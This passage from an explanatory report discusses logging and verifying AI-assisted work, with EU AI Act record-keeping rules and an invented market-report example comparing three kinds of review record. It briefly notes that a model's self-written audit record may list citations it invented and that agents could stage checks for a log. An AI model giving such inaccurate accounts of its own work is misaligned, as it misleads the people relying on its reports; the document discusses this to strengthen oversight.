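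### The AI Act's logging rule

One EU rule requires a log to identify the people who did the checking. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in street footage with a database of suspects. Under Article 12(3) of the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets it out, the system must be able to record at least:

- the start and end of each use
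- the database it searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people involved in verifying the result

The log will usually name more than one person, because Article 14(5) forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The log has to identify these people, but Article 12(3) doesn't require it to show what they compared or whether they at first disagreed. The required entries would look the same whether the second person checked the match independently or simply accepted the first one's verdict.

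The duty is much vaguer for other high-risk systems. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act by appliedAI Institute, notes that the law doesn't specify which data to record and leaves that choice to a risk assessment.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The EU AI Act's *Article 12* now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Organisations that use such systems will then have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes by the company BAUER GROUP. This minimum is short, because a wrongly identified person may take longer to get a case to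 court.

### Genuine logs of poor checks

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a log entry, and an unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the entry since somebody outside the firm received the hash. The entry may still have been wrong from the start, and the signature is valid even if the check it records was careless. The SLSA specification describes software provenance as a claim by the system that built the software, and users have to trust that system to have recorded the steps faithfully.

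People can also stage activity for the log. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity meant to make them appear to be working. If a consultancy judged its analysts by how long they kept sources open, some would leave sources open while doing other work. AI agents make staging even easier, because an agent could open all 40 cited sources and copy a passage from each while the analyst is away. That might be a decent check, but the record should then name the agent as the checker.

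The AI can also write the log itself. *Stay traceable*, guidance for researchers from the scientific publisher Frontiers, includes prompts that request an audit record from the model at the end of a session. The record is supposed to list what the model did, the sources it used and how the researcher should verify the riskiest parts. It is useful as a to-do list but weak as evidence, because a model that invented a citation earlier in the session may well list it as a source. *Stay traceable* also warns that models progressively forget the beginning of long conversations, so a summary written at the end is least reliable for long sessions, which most need one. The program that runs the model can record its prompts, searches and opened files directly, without relying on the model's summary.

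Detailed logs can also expose sensitive information. A log of prompts may contain a client's secrets or a patient's history, and an employer can use a log of opened files to see how fast each person works. Binkyte and colleagues suggest releasing such material in tiers. A journal's reviewer might see the settings and the hashes, while a trusted auditor gets redacted logs. A hash can stand in for a long transcript without revealing it, and the author can later use the hash to prove that a released transcript is the original. Short entries are easier to guess. Anyone who suspects that a hidden entry reads "11%" can hash that text and compare the result, unless the software added random characters before hashing the entry.

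Deleting data from a hash chain is difficult too, because removing an entry breaks the chain. This is a problem when a client wants personal data erased. The usual solution is to store the sensitive text in a separate file and put only its salted hash (computed after adding random characters to the text) in the chain. The firm can then delete the file and leave the chain intact.

Somebody also has to read the log. If each of the 200 claims in the market report produced 20 events, the log would have 4,000 lines. Reading it at three seconds a line would take three hours and 20 minutes, and most lines would record nothing interesting. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether such logs help reviewers would require a study with people, which they haven't done. The Able case suggests that audit trails can expose manipulation when inspectors read them. But those inspectors were looking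 for manipulation, and an honest analyst who misreads a table leaves no suspicious pattern.

A client would do better to search the log for contradictions than to read it all the way through. A short program could list any suspicious blocks of ticks and every claim marked "checked against source" where the log doesn't show anyone opening the source. Some of these would have innocent explanations, such as the printed yearbook. The client could ask about the rest and spend the three hours opening sources.

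## A worked example: three records for one report

The market report is invented, and so are the names and figures in the three records that follow. The consultancy's draft 4 has 200 claims, five of which are wrong:

- Claim 31 cites a consumer survey that doesn't exist.
- Claim 164 cites a journal article that doesn't exist.
- Claim 112 gives last year's sales growth as 14%, but the yearbook has 11%.
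- Claim 78 gives a competitor's market share as 32%, but the cited company report has 23%.
- Claim 150 states that a 10% price rise cuts sales by 8% in all shops, but the regression covers only online shops.

Claims 31, 112 and 150 are among the 30 that the launch decision depends on.

Assuming two misquoted figures in 40 citations is conservative. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* pools 15 studies from 2017 or earlier and estimates that 14.5% of the statements that medical papers attributed to their sources were wrong. At that rate, 40 citations would contain about six such errors.

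### A general statement

> An AI model helped to draft this report, and our team reviewed all AI-generated content and takes full responsibility for it.

This record takes a minute to write. Suppose Ruth Harding, a director, has spent an hour reading the draft and noticed none of the five errors, because they all look plausible. The statement is still true, and it would also be true if she had found all five.

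The client learns that the consultancy used AI, but not which of the 200 claims to check first. An editor has nothing specific to send back. If the launch failed and the client sued, a court would have little basis for calling the statement false unless nobody had read the draft.

### A reliability decision

Harding could instead write the kind of decision that surveyors now have to make:

> Draft 4, 4 March. Prepared by Ruth Harding, director, who accepts responsibility for its use.
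>
> An AI model drafted chapters 2 to 5 and wrote the regression script. I assume the client's sales data are accurate. I am concerned that the model may have invented sources or misreported figures, and that the script may not do what the report describes. An analyst could lessen these concerns by opening the sources and checking the script against the sales file. I consider the report reliable enough for a launch decision if the client treats the price effect as approximate.

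This takes about half an hour if Harding has already read the draft and knows how her team used the model. Her two concerns cover all five errors, so the client could ask before launching whether anyone had opened the sources. An editor could send the report back until someone had. A court would have the name of someone who knew about both risks and how to reduce them.

Harding therefore has a good reason to order the checks, but also a reason to write something vaguer next time. Like the surveyors' decisions, her decision doesn't show whether anyone did the checks. Calling the price effect "approximate" could also mislead the client, who might expect a figure close to 8%.

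### A claim-level record

For the most detailed record, Tom Ellery, an analyst, lists all 200 claims before checking any of them.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Draft 4, with corrections in draft 5 |
| Sample | All 30 claims behind the launch decision; 20 random claims from the other 170; a software lookup of all 40 citations |
| Method | Found each answer in a source before looking at the draft's figure; compared the regression's data with the sales file |
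| Checker | Tom Ellery, who drafted no part of the report |
| Result | Three errors in the 30 decisive claims, none in the 20 random ones, and one more invented source from the lookup |
| Corrections | Two claims deleted, two figures changed |
| Evidence kept | Copies of the passages, the lookup's output, the script, the data and both regression results |
| Unchecked | 149 claims, including 20 with real sources that nobody opened |

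The entries for the five errors would look like this:

| Claim | Check | Result | Change in draft 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Lookup, then a search by hand | Missing evidence: no such survey | Deleted |
| 164 | Lookup, then a search by hand | Missing evidence: no such article | Deleted |
| 112 | Opened the yearbook | Number mismatch: page 41 has 11% | Changed to 11% |
| 150 | Compared the script with the sales file | Configuration mismatch: 6,240 of 10,400 rows, all from online shops | Reran on all rows; sales fall by 5% |
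| 78 | Lookup only | Source exists; nobody opened it | None |

The result labels come from *ARIS* (2026), which describes an AI research system. That system also has labels for an exact match and for harmless rounding. Fixed labels let a client sort the entries and count each kind of error.

Ellery also needs a rule for deciding whether a source is invented, so that someone else would reach the same verdict. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) has a suitable one for research papers. A citation counts as invented if a search finds no matching paper, or if the closest match differs in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors.

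Rerunning the regression script would have produced 8% again. The error is visible in the row count, which shows that the script left out 40% of the sales data. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in an AI system that checks research papers, where a rerun counts as evidence for a claim only if the data, measure and model match those in the claim.

Like Ellery's record, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports its random and suspicious cases separately, but it still has placeholders where both groups' results should be. Software could easily block the release of a record with blank results.

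The sample of 20 claims contained no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with as many as 22 errors among the 170 claims, and the lookup had already found one error.

| Error | General statement | Reliability decision | Claim-level record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented survey (31) | No sign of it | General warning about sources | Found |
| Invented article (164) | No sign of it | General warning about sources | Found |
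| Wrong sales growth (112) | No sign of it | General warning about figures | Found |
| Wrong market share (78) | No sign of it | General warning about figures | Missed, but listed as unopened |
| Wrong regression sample (150) | No sign of it | General warning about the script | Found |

Customers are less sensitive to the product's price than draft 4 suggested, so the client can now reconsider that price. The client can also pay someone to open the other 20 sources. An editor can ask for any entry. A court can see that nobody checked claim 78 and that the consultancy told the client so.

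The claim-level record can still miss a misprint in the yearbook, a competitor that the report never mentions, and any error that Ellery looked at and didn't recognise. The example is generous about his ability to recognise errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid test claims with known answers among AI-written statements that PhD students were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which they weighed AI agents' evidence against their own.

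### How long the claim-level record takes

| Task | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the claims | An AI model extracts them and Ellery corrects the list | 30 |
| Looking up 40 citations | 3 minutes for the software, then 5 for each of four flags | 23 |
| Checking 49 claims | 8 minutes each | 392 |
| Checking the regression | The script runs without repairs | 60 |
| Filling in 51 entries | 1 minute each | 51 |
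| Writing the summary | | 15 |
| Total | | 571 |

The total is about nine and a half hours, of which only 96 minutes are spent on the list, the entries and the summary. People who object to the burden of a full record are therefore mostly objecting to checking that a careful consultancy would have to do anyway.

The total depends most on the assumption of eight minutes a claim. The students in Huang and colleagues' study spent more than 400 hours on 621 claims, or about 39 minutes a claim over four rounds, and a single hard claim could take hours. Looking up a figure in a yearbook is easier, but if Ellery needed 20 minutes a claim, the total would rise to about 19 hours.

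An hour for the regression is also optimistic unless the files are in good order. The *American Journal of Political Science* had outsiders replicate its authors' analyses and prepare the files for release, which took an average of eight person-hours per manuscript, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The lookup is worth the little time it takes. In a test described in LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer added fake cases to a real brief, and the software found them in one to three minutes. Market surveys are harder to look up than court cases, so the estimate allows for two false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose a nonexistent case, but finding a misquotation requires the text of the opinion. The lookup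 missed the problem with claim 78 for the same reason.

AI could shorten the rest. Reviewers who used Yue and colleagues' system spent 74.1% less time on a paper than reviewers working alone, and found 9.4 problems instead of 5.6. A similar saving on the 49 claims would bring the total below five hours, but nobody has tested the system on market reports.

### Matching the effort to the harm

Nine and a half hours is reasonable for a product launch and absurd for a spelling check. A rough rule is to check a claim when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

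chance of an error × detection rate × harm > cost of the check

At $120 an hour, eight minutes of checking and one of recording cost $18. If 5% of similar claims are wrong and the check finds 90% of the errors, it pays for itself when an error would cost more than $400, because 18 / (0.05 × 0.9) = 400. A wrong price effect could easily cost the client far more than that, while a wrong founding date for a competitor would probably cost nothing. The calculation also has to count harm to people other than the client. An error in a report on welfare payments, like Deloitte's, could hurt people who never see it.

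For a minor use, one line is enough: "An AI model corrected the spelling in draft 4, and Tom Ellery compared the versions and found no changes to figures or sources." The comparison matters because a team can mistake a change of substance for formatting. Weaver and colleagues suggest that a use is minor if a peer wouldn't reasonably need to know about it to judge how reliable the work is. They warn that many small uses can add up to a substantial one.

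For a background chapter whose errors the client could fix later, a paragraph might be enough. It would give the sample size, the kind of check, the errors found and the claims left unchecked. The launch recommendation needs the full record. If an error could injure someone or cost them their income, a second person should also repeat the checks on the decisive claims.

Surveying firms already have much of what they need to sort their work this way. Pullinger and Rowlands' standard requires them to keep a register of AI risks that records the likelihood and impact of each risk and rates it red, amber or green, or on a similar scale. A firm could require one line for green, a paragraph for amber and a full record for red. The standard doesn't link its ratings to the length of the record, but doing so would save firms from inventing another scale.

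### What to publish, keep and capture

| Field | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and kinds of check | Published | Readers need both to estimate how many errors remain |
| Errors found, including corrected ones | Published | They suggest how reliable the unchecked claims are |
| Unchecked claims | Published | The client can have them checked before acting |
| Responsible person | Published | Readers know whom to ask |
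| Checker's name | Kept for inspection | An auditor needs it, but publishing it could make a junior analyst hide errors |
| Entries for each claim | Kept for inspection | Few readers want 51 entries, but an auditor does |
| Copies of sources, and the sales data | Kept for inspection | Copyright and confidentiality |
| Rejected software flags, with reasons | Kept for inspection | They would distract readers, but one of them may be a real error |
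| Times and file versions | Captured by software | People forget, and some backdate |
| Model, prompts and files searched | Captured by software | Copying them by hand is slow and causes mistakes |
| Random draw | Captured by software | Ellery can't quietly draw a second sample |
| Rows used in the regression | Captured by software | The program already has the exact number |

The consultancy should also print the version number in the published summary. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* that if someone edits a claim after it was approved, the genuine evidence and approval can make it look better supported than it is. If Harding rewrote claim 112 in draft 6, software could compare the versions and set the claim's entry back to "unchecked".

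An outsider needs instructions to use the regression files. The American Journal of Political Science's *Quantitative Data Verification Checklist* (2023) asks authors for a plain text file that lists every file and the order to run them in, and for a codebook that defines every variable. A codebook entry such as "sales: units sold online" might have revealed the error in claim 150 before anyone counted rows.

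Some researchers already publish what remains unchecked in their work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of AI question-answering, comes with a ledger that links each numerical claim to a file and line. Software has confirmed that the numbers match, but the paper states that independent human sign-off is still pending. Readers can therefore be more confident that the numbers were copied correctly than that they were interpreted correctly.

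### Re-checking five entries

Ellery could have invented the whole claim-level record, so the client should test it:

1. The consultancy hands over the finished record and stops editing it.
2. The client uses a random number generator to draw five of the 51 checked claims.
3. An outside analyst receives the five claims and their sources, but not Ellery's results, and repeats each check.
4. The outside analyst compares the results, looks at the evidence Ellery kept, and confirms that his corrections reached the final report.

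Suppose the draw gives claims 9, 58, 112, 150 and 187. The outside analyst's results agree with Ellery's for four of them. Ellery marked claim 58 as an exact match, but the analyst finds that the source's figure is for the previous year. Ellery's file has a copy of the right page, so he probably did the check and misread the date. If the file had no copy and the consultancy had never paid to get past the source's paywall, the client should suspect that he didn't do the check and send the whole record back.

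One honest mismatch isn't alarming. When Huang and colleagues asked their experts to judge the same claims again about a month later, 92.7% of the answers matched the earlier ones. At that rate, five re-checks by careful people would still turn up at least one disagreement 32% of the time. A sensible response to the mismatch on claim 58 is to draw ten more entries.

If Ellery had made up 20 of the 51 entries, the client's five draws would include at least one of them 93% of the time. With three made-up entries, the chance would be only 27%. A client who suspects that about 5% of a consultancy's entries are wrong would need 45 draws, perhaps spread over nine reports, for a 90% chance of finding one. Claim 78 can't come up in these draws because nobody checked it. Since the draws test only the record, the client still has to decide what to do about the 149 unchecked claims.

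The client could also question Ellery. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose something similar for companies that develop AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Ellery should be able to explain in a minute or two how he noticed the missing rows, while an analyst who had let an AI agent fill in the record might struggle to explain it.

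Most re-checks should take about as long as the original checks, so five would need 40 minutes, or about an hour and a half if the regression is among them. AI agents could examine the regression more thoroughly, though they can make mistakes too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that agents tested how well the findings of ten management studies held up under other analyses, at a median cost of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper.

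The outside analyst should time the re-checks. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how easy a report is to audit by the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given its evidence and sources. If the five entries take 20 minutes each instead of eight, Ellery probably left out page numbers or passages, and the consultancy should add those fields to its template before the next report.
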